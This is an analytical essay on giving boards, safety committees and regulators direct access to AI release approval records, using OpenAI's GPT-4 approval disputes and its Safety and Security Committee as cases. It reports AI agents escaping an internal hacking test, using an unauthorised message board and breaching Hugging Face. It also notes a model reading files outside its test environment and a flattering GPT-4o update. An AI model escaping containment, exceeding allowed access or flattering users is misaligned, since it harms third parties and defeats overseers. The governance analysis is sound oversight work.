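# Giving boards, safety committees and regulators direct access to AI safety approval records

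## What an approval record contains and what a summary can leave out

Companies that build large AI models test each new one before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon or break into computer systems, and for bad behaviour, such as deceiving users. Someone then decides whether to release the model and on what conditions. The documents behind this decision, called the sign-off, make up the approval record. They show what the reviewers looked at, the test results, the objections, the conditions, and who decided and when.

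Overseers have a duty to check that management makes these decisions properly. They include company directors, the committees that directors set up, and government regulators. Directors often have a legal duty to monitor serious risks. Overseers seldom work from the approval record. They usually get an executive summary, a short account prepared by or through management for people who will not read the full record. Direct access would instead give overseers a right to obtain the records and question the reviewers without management choosing what to show.

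### From first test to release

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 is a useful example because the company has published both its review rules and a long account of the result. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's policy on risks of severe harm, every covered model first goes through automated tests with warning levels that staff set in advance. To find the most that a determined attacker could get out of the model, testers use its most capable settings and a variant that hardly ever refuses. Few people outside the testing teams are likely to see the raw results or the notes on which variant ran under which settings. Staff condense this material into a Capabilities Report, along with any observations that affect how to read the numbers.

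That report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms. The panel may conclude that the model has crossed a danger threshold, that it has not, or that it needs further examination, for instance by experts who try to make it misbehave. If a model needs protections, staff also write a Safeguards Report covering the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protections against each, how well they work, the remaining risk and any notable gaps in the information. The panel can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the protections insufficient and propose other conditions. OpenAI has committed to documenting the reports, the panel's decision and its reasoning.

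Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, according to the company's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). At that level the rules require safeguards even for use inside the company, and OpenAI paused internal work that did not yet comply. OpenAI also put conditions on the release, announcing before launch that advanced cybersecurity work would go first to a group of testers. Conditions can make up most of a decision, as when Anthropic decided not to make an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive security work.

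At OpenAI, the panel makes a recommendation, but the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and may do so without the panel. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document on compliance with Californian and European law, adds a written justification for accepting the remaining risk, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This may be the most useful page in the file for an overseer, who can use those conditions to judge when to reopen the decision.

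The record should also include objections, which are easy to lose, especially when they have no numbers attached. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is a rare public account of one. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and fed their anger and doubts. Automated tests had looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers had felt that the behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway, and began a full rollback three days after completing the rollout. The decision-makers knew about the testers' unease. But a one-line report telling a board that tests and user trials were positive would have been accurate while leaving out this important warning.

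The public gets a system card when a model is released. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, describes such cards as technical reports on how AI systems are "developed, evaluated and deployed". The record should keep growing after release. In the four weeks after Astra's launch, OpenAI corrected its scores on a health test staff had misconfigured, rewrote parts of the alignment section, and added appendices on two further models and on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Approval of the model does not obviously cover an always-on agent, but OpenAI's rules call for a new review when a significant change in deployment makes the old reports no longer reasonably applicable.

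Each audience sees a different part of the approval record. OpenAI's employees may request a summary of the test results and the panel's recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports and information from OpenAI's leadership. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) provides for periodic risk reports, which the chief executive and a designated safety officer approve and then share with the board, along with the internal feedback. Criticism should therefore reach Anthropic's directors together with the conclusion, though at both companies the board receives this material from management.

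### Four ways a summary can mislead

Briefing papers for boards are rarely public. System cards are a fair substitute for studying what a summary leaves out, because they contain both an executive summary and the full text.

The most obvious way a summary can fail is by leaving something out. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages and opens with a four-page summary. The section on chemical and biological weapons reports how experts rated the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4. Two chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. The executive summary gives the company's overall judgement but doesn't mention this disagreement. An overseer would need to know about it to tell how settled the judgement was, though the omission itself seems harmless, since the 0 made the model look less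 dangerous and a summary has to leave out most details.

A summary can also include a finding but state it more or less firmly than the full document does. In the same card's summary, Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. In the body, the company writes that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes this threshold, and that it has treated earlier models as passing it to be conservative. The summary leaves out this doubt, which makes the risk sound more certain. A summary could just as easily soften a warning, and a reader is less likely to ask about a softened sentence than about a missing one.

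A summary can also report an approval that nobody gave, even if its writer isn't lying. A manager may hear that the panel has "reviewed" a feature and write that the panel approved it, or may treat the approval of a model as covering the tools that ship with it. This should be the easiest failure to check, since a sign-off has a name and a date on it.

Finally, the summary may describe a different version of the model from the one the company released. Models change until shortly before launch, and developers save many snapshots along the way. In its summary of catastrophic risk findings for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says that all the evaluations in that section ran on the final snapshot. Two pages later, it explains that several scores came from an earlier snapshot without the usual safeguards. Anthropic had a sound reason to use that snapshot, which it calls representative, because models with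 safeguards tend to refuse questions about weapons and so look less capable than they are. But someone who read only the summary would still think that all the scores came from the final snapshot.

OpenAI has faced a complaint of the same kind. The Decoder reported that a former technical employee called it bad practice to test intermediate versions, and that the company said these were nearly identical to the final models. An overseer can examine that claim only if the record identifies both versions. Even identical models may need separate sign-offs. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model released under two names. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. A director who read only that "the model passed" would not know which of the two the reviewers meant.

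### Four properties of a usable record

Giving overseers the record helps only if the record is good enough to check a summary against. First, it has to be unaltered. Two copies of Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 differ by a word in their executive summaries. The risk from the model's alignment remains "very low" in the copy on Anthropic's own site and "low" in a copy on another site. The explanation may well be ordinary, such as a correction between editions, but someone with only one copy would have no reason to look for it. With a tamper-evident log, anyone who kept an earlier fingerprint of the log (a short code computed from its contents) can detect a later change or deletion.

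A record is complete if it contains every decision that should be in it. A log that nobody has altered can still lack a decision that nobody entered, and checking its fingerprint won't reveal the omission. To find it, an overseer needs something independent to compare the record with, such as a list of everything the company shipped.

The contents also have to be true. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 at first misstated which puzzles from a reasoning benchmark the company had trained the model on, and Anthropic corrected this in a dated change log. OpenAI's misconfigured health test was a similar error. Both documents were genuine but contained errors. To catch such errors, someone has to rerun the test or question the person who ran it.

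How frankly the reviewer answers will depend partly on whom they report to and who decides their pay, promotion and dismissal. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had broken up the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and told TNW that its leaders for the various risk areas all report to the head of safety (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). A director would also want to know whom the head of safety reports to.

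The last property is that the overseer can get the record without management's permission. A right to demand documents from executives, like the one OpenAI's committee has, is very useful, but the executives still assemble the documents, and directors cannot request documents they don't know exist.

### Three features and one approval

Suppose a company releases an assistant that can now browse the web, remember past conversations and run programs on the user's computer. The review panel approved browsing on condition that the assistant cannot make payments. It postponed its decision on memory and never discussed running programs. The board reads in a half-page summary that the panel has approved the release. A dispute at OpenAI over GPT-4's approvals concerned a similar case.

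| Failure | Wording in the summary | Entry in the approval record | Property that the check relies on most |
|---|---|---|---|
| An approval nobody gave | "The panel has approved the release" | One sign-off, for browsing | Completeness. Otherwise the other two sign-offs might simply be missing from the file |
| An omitted finding | Nothing | Hidden text on web pages took control of the assistant in 9 of 200 trials | Completeness. The test report has to be in the file |
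| A softened finding | "Reviewers suggested limits on payments" | "Do not release without a block on payments" | No alteration. The reviewers' own words have to survive |
| The wrong version | "Tests covered the new assistant" | Tests ran on the 2 March version; the company shipped the 20 March version | Truth. The dates have to match what the testers ran and what users received |

All of these checks require access to the approval records. If a director asks the chief executive for the sign-offs and receives the same half-page summary again, the records' other properties don't help the director.

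A fingerprint of an approval record can reveal later changes, but it can't show whether the record was true when it was written. Suppose a manager hears of the director's request and adds the words "memory and program use" to the browsing sign-off. A director who had kept an earlier fingerprint of the file would catch the change. But if the manager had entered false approvals for both features on the day of the meeting, the file would look complete and the fingerprint would match, because nobody had altered the file since. The director could open it at will, but would learn that the panel had approved only browsing by talking to its members.

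### The case for summaries

Summaries are still useful. Most outside directors work part-time, and few could evaluate a virology test. The documents are also long. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, the executive summary of findings takes up about four pages, while the section on misaligned models runs from page 17 to at least page 76. A board that received only the full text might well read less overall and less of what matters.

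Raw results can mislead too. On one virology test in the Mythos 5.1 card, Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.55. On an older version of the same test, Opus 5 led by 0.59 to 0.56. Anthropic's evaluators don't consider these shifts meaningful, but a director who saw the table without guidance could easily read a trend into it.

Companies sometimes disclose bad news in their summaries. OpenAI's Astra card opens with a seven-point overview, and the fifth point is that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. The executive summary for Mythos 5.1 includes an incident in which the model exploited a flaw in its test environment to read files outside it. A director who read only those pages would know where to start asking questions. With direct access, that director could check any one line against the test report behind it in an afternoon, without reading 200 pages. Managers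 who know that a director may do this have a reason to write each line carefully.

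## OpenAI's board and the GPT-4 approvals, 2022 to 2023

The directors who oversaw OpenAI in 2022 and 2023 depended heavily on the chief executive, Sam Altman, for information about the company. Three disputes from those years concern safety approvals for GPT-4 and a later version, GPT-4 Turbo. The disputes involve different claims and people, though press accounts often conflate them. Some of the evidence is much stronger than the rest.

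A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI at the time. By autumn 2023 it had six members: Altman, his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. A different body, the Deployment Safety Board, gave safety approvals. OpenAI ran it jointly with Microsoft, its main investor. In a document for the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, OpenAI said the Deployment Safety Board approved decisions by either company to deploy models above a certain capability threshold.

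Outsiders did not know exactly what the safety board had to review. In August 2024, US members of Congress Warren and Trahan (2024) wrote to Altman to ask what the threshold for review was and how the board made decisions. Without those details, outsiders could not tell whether a missing sign-off broke a rule.

Most of the public evidence comes from a book about OpenAI by Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, based on insiders' accounts, and from sworn testimony in *Musk v. Altman*. In that lawsuit, which went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026, Elon Musk accused Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. Witnesses under oath risk prosecution if they lie, but they can still misremember or repeat what somebody else told them.

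### Three enhancements, one approval

In winter 2022 Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a digest of an excerpt from Hagey's book, says Toner later learned that the safety board had approved only one. TBPN Digest (2025), which also retells Hagey's account, adds that Toner found this out by asking for the documentation. All of this comes from journalism, and both digests are secondhand accounts of it.

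Altman's claim was about a particular body and a particular number of decisions, so Toner could check it by counting sign-offs in the paperwork, which a director can do without expertise in machine learning. That matters because, in the same account, Toner and McCauley felt they lacked the technical depth to judge how risky the GPT models were, and the directors had spent a year deadlocked over which AI safety expert to add to the board.

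The mismatch doesn't prove that Altman lied. The safety board might have discussed all three enhancements and approved one, and Altman might have misremembered the meeting as approving all three. But either way, the directors would have been misinformed about something they had few other ways to check.

The discrepancy did not lead to Altman's removal at the time, and he ran the company for roughly another year, but it added to a pattern the directors were starting to notice. Toner testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, the Daily Journal reported. This didn't surprise her, according to courtroom notes by Lopatto (2026), because she was used to the board not knowing much. She concluded that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role". In summer 2023 a director learned by chance that the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund was allegedly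 not paying its intended investors, according to Hagey's account as retold in Futurism's *Trial by Fire*. The directors needed months more to learn that Altman personally owned the fund.

McCauley told the court under oath that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", as Piedmont Exedra reported, and that OpenAI's structure only worked if its leaders kept the board informed. Her testimony also supports the general complaint about candour. It is weaker evidence about the three enhancements, for which the safety board's own file would be the best source.

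### The test in India

Also in 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India as part of a new version of its Bing search engine. The safety board had not yet approved the model, according to Warren and Trahan's letter, which relied on a June 2024 New York Times report. According to Hagey, Altman didn't tell the directors.

The test launched without the safety board's sign-off, and the people who knew this did not tell the people who were supposed to oversee it. This time nobody had claimed that the safety board had approved the test, so directors had no false statement to check.

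The facts instead came out through a former OpenAI employee who blew the whistle and journalists who followed up. Microsoft at first denied that the test had taken place, then admitted that it had. That admission makes this the best supported of the three episodes on the basic facts, even though most of the public account comes from news reporting. It is less certain what Altman knew and when.

Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified about the India test at the trial. She thought that the model itself posed little risk, but that the precedent mattered. A company that skips its review for a fairly harmless model teaches its staff that the review is optional, and they may remember that when a more dangerous model is running late. Reviewing every small trial does take time, and people learn to get around rules they find pointless, which is presumably why the safety board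 had a capability threshold. A company that wants to exempt small trials should write the exception into its rules, where an overseer can see it.

Musk's lawyers had called Campbell to testify, but she did not side with him on everything. When the directors fired Altman in November 2023, she signed the employees' letter asking for his return because she feared that OpenAI's staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. She also said that Musk's company, xAI, probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI, according to a trial report carried by Sarkari Forms. But she had reasons to be critical of OpenAI, which she had left after it dissolved her team.

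Warren and Trahan cited the India test when they asked for a detailed account of every time an OpenAI product had bypassed safety protocols. They also asked for a flowchart of the review process showing who could veto a release and who could overrule a veto. A regulator would need similar information. But the two legislators had to request it in a letter to Altman, the executive whose conduct had prompted their questions, and hope for a full answer.

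### The claimed exemption for GPT-4 Turbo

The third dispute is over Altman's claim that a model didn't need a review at all. He made it to Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, and not to the directors. In a video deposition that jurors watched on 6 May 2026, Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not have to go through the safety board. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports that a lawyer asked her whether Altman was telling the truth, and Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that she answered "no".

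Murati checked what Altman had told her by asking Jason Kwon, the company's general counsel. Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026) quotes her testimony that what Kwon said and what Altman said were "not the same thing". She then sent the model to the safety board anyway. On her account, the control worked because a senior executive doubted what she had heard, knew whom to ask and had the authority to insist on a review. A junior product manager who heard the same thing from the chief executive might well have shipped the model.

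Murati's testimony is first-hand on what Altman and Kwon each told her, but less conclusive on why their accounts differed. Kwon could have given Altman a hedged answer that Altman heard as a yes. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, judged that Murati's own documents mostly confuse her story of Altman's removal.

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side had hired as an expert on nonprofit governance, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. This seems right as a principle of oversight, but the assumption of no review conflicts with Murati's testimony that the model did go to review. Schizer was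 giving an opinion on assumed facts, so his answer is not evidence that the release went unreviewed.

In autumn 2023 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, wrote a 52-page memo for the three outside directors, arguing that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying". One section was titled "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB" (the Deployment Safety Board). OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, questioned him about it under oath on 1 October 2025. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, all the screenshots in that section came from Mira Murati, and Sutskever had never spoken to Jason Kwon about it. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board. He told Eddy that at the time he thought he knew whether Altman had supported or opposed a review, but only second-hand.

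Sutskever's memo therefore adds no independent evidence to Murati's account, although a reader who saw both could easily count them as two sources. Sutskever himself called second-hand knowledge "an invitation for further investigation". He had suggested in the memo that the directors speak to several named employees, but he didn't know whether any of the directors had done so and couldn't recall discussing it with them.

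### The outside review and the verdict

The directors dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. He returned within days, after staff threatened to leave en masse, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. A committee of two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, then hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, according to a statement reproduced in 9to5Mac (2024). The old board seems to have gathered far less material before it dismissed Altman.

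According to OpenAI's summary of the review, WilmerHale concluded that a breakdown in trust had led to the dismissal and that the old board's public statement accurately described its decision and reasons. The firm found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also criticised the directors for not foreseeing how far the dismissal would destabilise the company and for giving Altman no chance to respond to their concerns (Gerut, 2024, *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*).

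Taylor said the old board's concerns had not been about product safety or security, and that there had been "simply a breakdown in trust". He and Summers repeated the point in a 2024 reply in The Economist to an article by Toner and McCauley. They wrote that WilmerHale, in its review, had rejected the idea that any safety concern made replacing Altman necessary, according to Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*.

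WilmerHale's finding about the old board's motives is serious evidence against the view that the board fired Altman to stop a dangerous product. It is weaker evidence about the approvals, because it leaves open whether the safety board approved one enhancement or three. Directors can lose trust in a chief executive because of what he tells them about safety reviews, even if they don't think any particular model is dangerous. Campbell likewise worried about the process in the India test and not much about the model.

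The lawyers may have answered that question, but OpenAI published only a summary of their report (OODAloop, 2024), so outsiders can't tell whether the lawyers compared Altman's claims with the safety board's files. Sutskever, whom the investigators interviewed, saw no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, but felt too far removed from the investigation to judge its integrity.

When Altman testified in May 2026, he was asked about his honesty and replied, "I have heard people say that," according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He also told the jury that Musk, who was suing him, had pushed for a controlling stake in OpenAI or a merger with Tesla, and had wanted control to pass to his children after his death, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported. This testimony bears on Musk's motives for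 suing, but hardly on what Altman told the directors or Murati.

OpenAI won the case. Musk claimed that his $38 million in early donations had created a charitable trust and that OpenAI had broken it. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reported that Molo, in his closing argument, also accused Altman and Brockman of failing to prioritise safety. But the jury could find for OpenAI without deciding whether Altman had misreported an approval, so the verdict neither confirms nor refutes the testimony about GPT-4 Turbo.

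### What direct access would have changed

If directors had had a standing right to open the safety board's files, they would probably have discovered within days that the claim about the three enhancements was wrong. Any of them could have looked up the sign-offs after the meeting and found only one. Toner learned that there was only one because she thought to ask for documents. If the directors had known straight away, they could have told management to hold back the other two enhancements until the safety board had decided on them. They could also have asked Altman for an explanation while everyone still remembered the meeting.

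Routine access would also have made the question less awkward. When a director who normally relies on the chief executive suddenly asks for proof, it sounds like an accusation. By autumn 2023 relations were so bad that Sutskever sent his memo as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman, who he feared would "find a way to make [the directors' discussions] disappear". A director who opens the approval files every month doesn't need to take such precautions.

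The India test would have been harder to catch. A director with full access to the approval file would have found nothing about it and had no reason to expect an entry. Even comparing the file with OpenAI's own list of releases might not have revealed the test, because Microsoft ran it on its own search engine. The directors would have needed launch information from Microsoft, or a release system that blocks any model without a valid sign-off.

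Direct access to the reviewers might have helped more than access to the files. A director could have asked the safety board's members, without executives present, whether they knew of anything in use that they hadn't approved. That would have worked only if at least one member had heard about the use in India and felt free to say so. The whistleblower's role suggests that somebody at OpenAI knew, though not necessarily a member of the safety board.

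For GPT-4 Turbo, the useful record would have been the exemption itself. If OpenAI had required every exemption to be in writing, with a lawyer's name and reasons, Altman would have had to produce one. Murati could have read it, and so could the directors before they relied on Sutskever's memo. A written exemption from Kwon would have supported Altman, and the lack of one would have supported Murati. Direct access therefore protects executives from false accusations as well as exposing false assurances. In November 2023, the outside directors had replaced the chief executive's filtered account with another, which drew on screenshots that a senior colleague had supplied.

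None of this would have told the directors whether the safety board's reviews were any good. Toner testified that its methods had become "somewhat less slapdash". Labenz, an outside tester of GPT-4 before its release, recalled in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* that a version OpenAI expected to refuse unsafe requests did not refuse when he asked how to kill as many people as possible. He told OpenAI that he supported the launch, but that the company was nowhere close to having the model under control. A director who found a valid sign-off for GPT-4 would still have wanted to read such an objection and learn how the reviewers had answered it.

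In December 2023, a month after the dismissal, OpenAI announced that a new Safety Advisory Group would send safety reports to both the executives and the board, and that the board could reverse the executives' decisions (The Star, *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions*, 2023). OpenAI later gave much of the board's role to a Safety and Security Committee. Sending reports straight to the board would make it harder to present one approval as three. It would help less with a model like the one in India, because a model that never enters review produces no report.

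## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee since the restructuring

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors may pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. It also kept the Safety and Security Committee as part of its own board. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities, so OpenAI wanted their consent. They agreed not to object in return for written commitments, several of which concern the committee's powers and the information it receives.

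### The committee's rights, clause by clause

Four of the 28 clauses in the California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) largely determine what the committee can see and do.

Clause 9 puts the committee in charge of overseeing and reviewing how OpenAI handles safety and security when it develops and deploys models. It also requires a contract between the nonprofit and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions in this area. The clause ties that right to OpenAI's practice before the restructuring and to a board resolution of September 2024. *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a campaign by staff of two advocacy groups that opposed the restructuring, points out that the resolution is not public. OpenAI has to give California the contract but hadn't published it by September 2026.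 Outsiders therefore can't tell which actions need the committee's approval, though model releases presumably do and risky internal experiments might not.

Clause 11 is the strongest. It lets the committee require safeguards and halt a release even where the model's risk level would otherwise permit it. The committee can hold a model back because the evidence is thin, without having to show that the model is dangerous, which gives executives a good reason to supply more evidence.

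The committee's chair must sit on the nonprofit's board and not on the company's, so at least one member has no duties to the company's shareholders. In return, under clause 10, the chair can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and receives everything the company regularly shares with that board, as well as anything further it shares with the board about AI safety and security. The first chair under the agreement is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University.

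Clause 10 entitles Kolter only to what the company's directors receive. If executives send the directors a half-page summary that leaves out an incident, he gets the same summary and has no right under the clause to hear about the incident. In 2022, a similar right would have let him hear Altman's disputed claim about the three GPT-4 approvals, but not see the paperwork that contradicted it.

Clause 13 offers more, because it requires the company to give the nonprofit, free of charge, the staff and resources it reasonably needs for its mission, including advanced research, AI models and access to employees. The committee could argue that this covers safety test reports and the people who wrote them, since nobody can oversee safety without them. If the company and the nonprofit can't agree on what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. But the clause doesn't mention approval records,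 test results or incident logs. The right also belongs to the nonprofit as a whole rather than to the committee, and almost all the board members who would settle a dispute are also directors of the company.

Delaware's terms are nearly the same. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the committee stays with the nonprofit and can halt releases, and its chair receives the same information as under California's clause 10. The nonprofit again gets access to the company's research and employees, with no mention of safety records. Both states also required that, within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including Kolter, not sit on the company's board.

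The attorneys general secured less access for themselves. Under clause 18, senior people from the company meet California's office every quarter, and members of the nonprofit's Mission and Strategy Committee, which is separate from Kolter's committee, are available twice a year. OpenAI helps to set the agenda and supplies "timely information". California can demand documents and hire experts at the nonprofit's expense when the nonprofit plans to approve certain corporate changes, such as a change of control, but the memorandum contains no similar right for safety decisions.

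### Two formal delays

Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman* on 12 May 2026 that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", according to the transcript quoted in Not For Private Gain (2026). He said the committee had "many other times" asked for information or more data before its final review, which also ended up delaying the model. He also said that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

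Kolter's account is good evidence that the committee does more than approve what management submits. He has firsthand knowledge, though he was also describing his own committee's performance. The public doesn't know which models he meant or what worried the committee, so it is hard to say whether two formal delays is a lot. The lack of pushback could mean that executives respect the committee, or that it has never asked for anything very expensive.

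The informal delays are more relevant to access. In those cases the committee decided it needed more information and asked for it, and the release was delayed. So in practice the committee can use its power over releases to get information, and this gives it more leverage than clause 10 does. But this only works when there is a release to delay and the committee knows enough to ask.

### What staff knew before the Hugging Face break-in

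On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents running on its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. The agents were taking an internal test of hacking ability and should have had no internet access. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The prototype therefore did not go through a release review, the stage where the committee's questions had worked before.

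OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) gives most of the dates on which staff noticed something. Not For Private Gain adds the events of 27 June and 7 July.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board |
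| 27 June | Responders linked suspicious agent activity to the hacking test | They advised that stopping the test "was not required" |
| 4 to 7 July | Agents' activity knocked out an internal service | Staff opened a security incident on 5 July, made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security alert flagged unusual activity | Staff investigated and began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Investigators connected the activity to the intrusion that Hugging Face had announced on 16 July | OpenAI notified Hugging Face and went public the next day |

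Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI has largely conceded this, writing that it should have responded more quickly to some early signals and that weaknesses in how it escalated them contributed to the incident.

Accounts differ on how OpenAI learned of its loss of control. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, states that OpenAI claims to have learned of it only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. In its own posts, OpenAI credits an internal alert. A time-stamped incident log should quickly show which account is correct.

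The GPT-4 disputes were about what a chief executive had told people. In this case, by OpenAI's account, the leaders in charge of the July response didn't know what another team had seen about six weeks earlier, so the warning could get lost even if nobody misled anyone. If it never reached those leaders, it probably never reached the company's board either, and clause 10 entitled Kolter to no more than the board received.

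The usual approval record covers releases, so it also left out the decisions to let the test continue in June and to resume it in July. Those decisions mattered at least as much to Hugging Face as most releases would have. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. If it puts those approvals in writing, with names and reasons, the committee will have specific records to request.

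Direct access might have helped in July. A committee member who opened the incident log on 6 July could have asked why AI agents had overloaded an internal service, and whether anyone had seen similar behaviour before. Asking might have led them to the team that noticed the message board in May. But a part-time director would have had to read security logs over a holiday weekend, or have someone whose job was to read them.

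Some of the most useful records didn't exist, so a right to inspect records would not have given them to the committee. OpenAI has software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but nobody had turned it on for these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

### What OpenAI told the committee

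More is known about the days after the discovery than the weeks before it. In its post of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it was regularly briefing the committee on new security controls and their effects, and that the committee would oversee the company's review of the incident. Three days later, a spokesperson repeated that the committee would oversee the review (Fortune, 2026). On 28 July, OpenAI added that it would go through the completed review with the committee and the Safety Advisory Group.

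The public does not know what the committee heard before 19 July. Not For Private Gain wrote in September that it did not know whether the committee had played any part in the decisions that led to the break-in or had been told about the earlier containment failures. OpenAI's August post dates the agents' actions closely, sometimes to the second, but does not give the date when the committee first heard of a problem.

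What needs fixing depends on when the committee learned that agents were getting past their restrictions. If it learned in late June and let the tests go on, it misjudged the information it had, and access to more records might have made little difference. If it first heard after 19 July, the reporting failed. Critics have tended to assume the second, which seems more likely given what OpenAI has conceded about escalation, but nobody outside the company has shown it.

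OpenAI's published explanation focuses on the agents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that the technical report gives essentially none of the employees' reasoning. Senator Josh Hawley objected that OpenAI had "redacted many important details", according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation, but it also focused on how the models behaved. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, argue that investigators who concentrate on model behaviour risk building the company's defence for it, and should examine management's decisions. They are surely right at least about oversight, because the agents' messages can't show who judged on 27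 June that the test could continue, or whom that person told.

OpenAI's rules may not have helped, because in early September 2026 its *Preparedness Framework* still dated from April 2025, before the restructuring, and did not mention the committee's agreed power to halt releases. OpenAI had announced in August that it would update the document.

### Who works for the committee?

Not For Private Gain found no public evidence in September 2026 that the nonprofit employed anyone to help oversee the company. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mostly to give grants and run its general operations, and it still had no chief executive. OpenAI could have assigned staff to the committee without announcing it. But the committee's members are part-time directors, and reviewing frontier models and security incidents while supervising an investigation is more work than a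 few of them can easily do alone.

Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, came close to answering this criticism at the trial. A lawyer asked him whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research. Taylor indicated that it did not, and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He said the company is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety".

This makes some sense, because the people who understand OpenAI's models best work at the company, and clause 13 lets the nonprofit borrow them for free. A separate staff would cost money and might always lag behind. But borrowed employees still report to the company's managers, so an engineer whom the committee asks to check a manager's decision may have to go back to working for that manager. Taylor was also answering a question about research. Even if the company did all the research, the committee could still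 need two or three people of its own to read the results.

Critics also object to who sits on the boards. In September 2026, Kolter was the only one of the nonprofit's ten directors who did not also sit on the company's board, so every other member of the committee had duties to both organisations. OpenAI agreed to two protections against this conflict. Clause 8 requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security matters. Clause 21 requires directors who serve on both boards to take annual training on their separate duties.

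Not For Private Gain doubts that even conscientious directors can switch loyalties so cleanly. It also argues that money could tempt the nonprofit to favour speed when the public would benefit from caution, because the nonprofit has a right to extra shares if the company's share value grows at least tenfold within 15 years. By the campaign's later count, six of the ten directors have commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. They include the two newest, David Vélez and Robin Vince, who run Nubank and BNY, both customers of OpenAI. Their appointments were announced on the same day as the Hugging Face incident.

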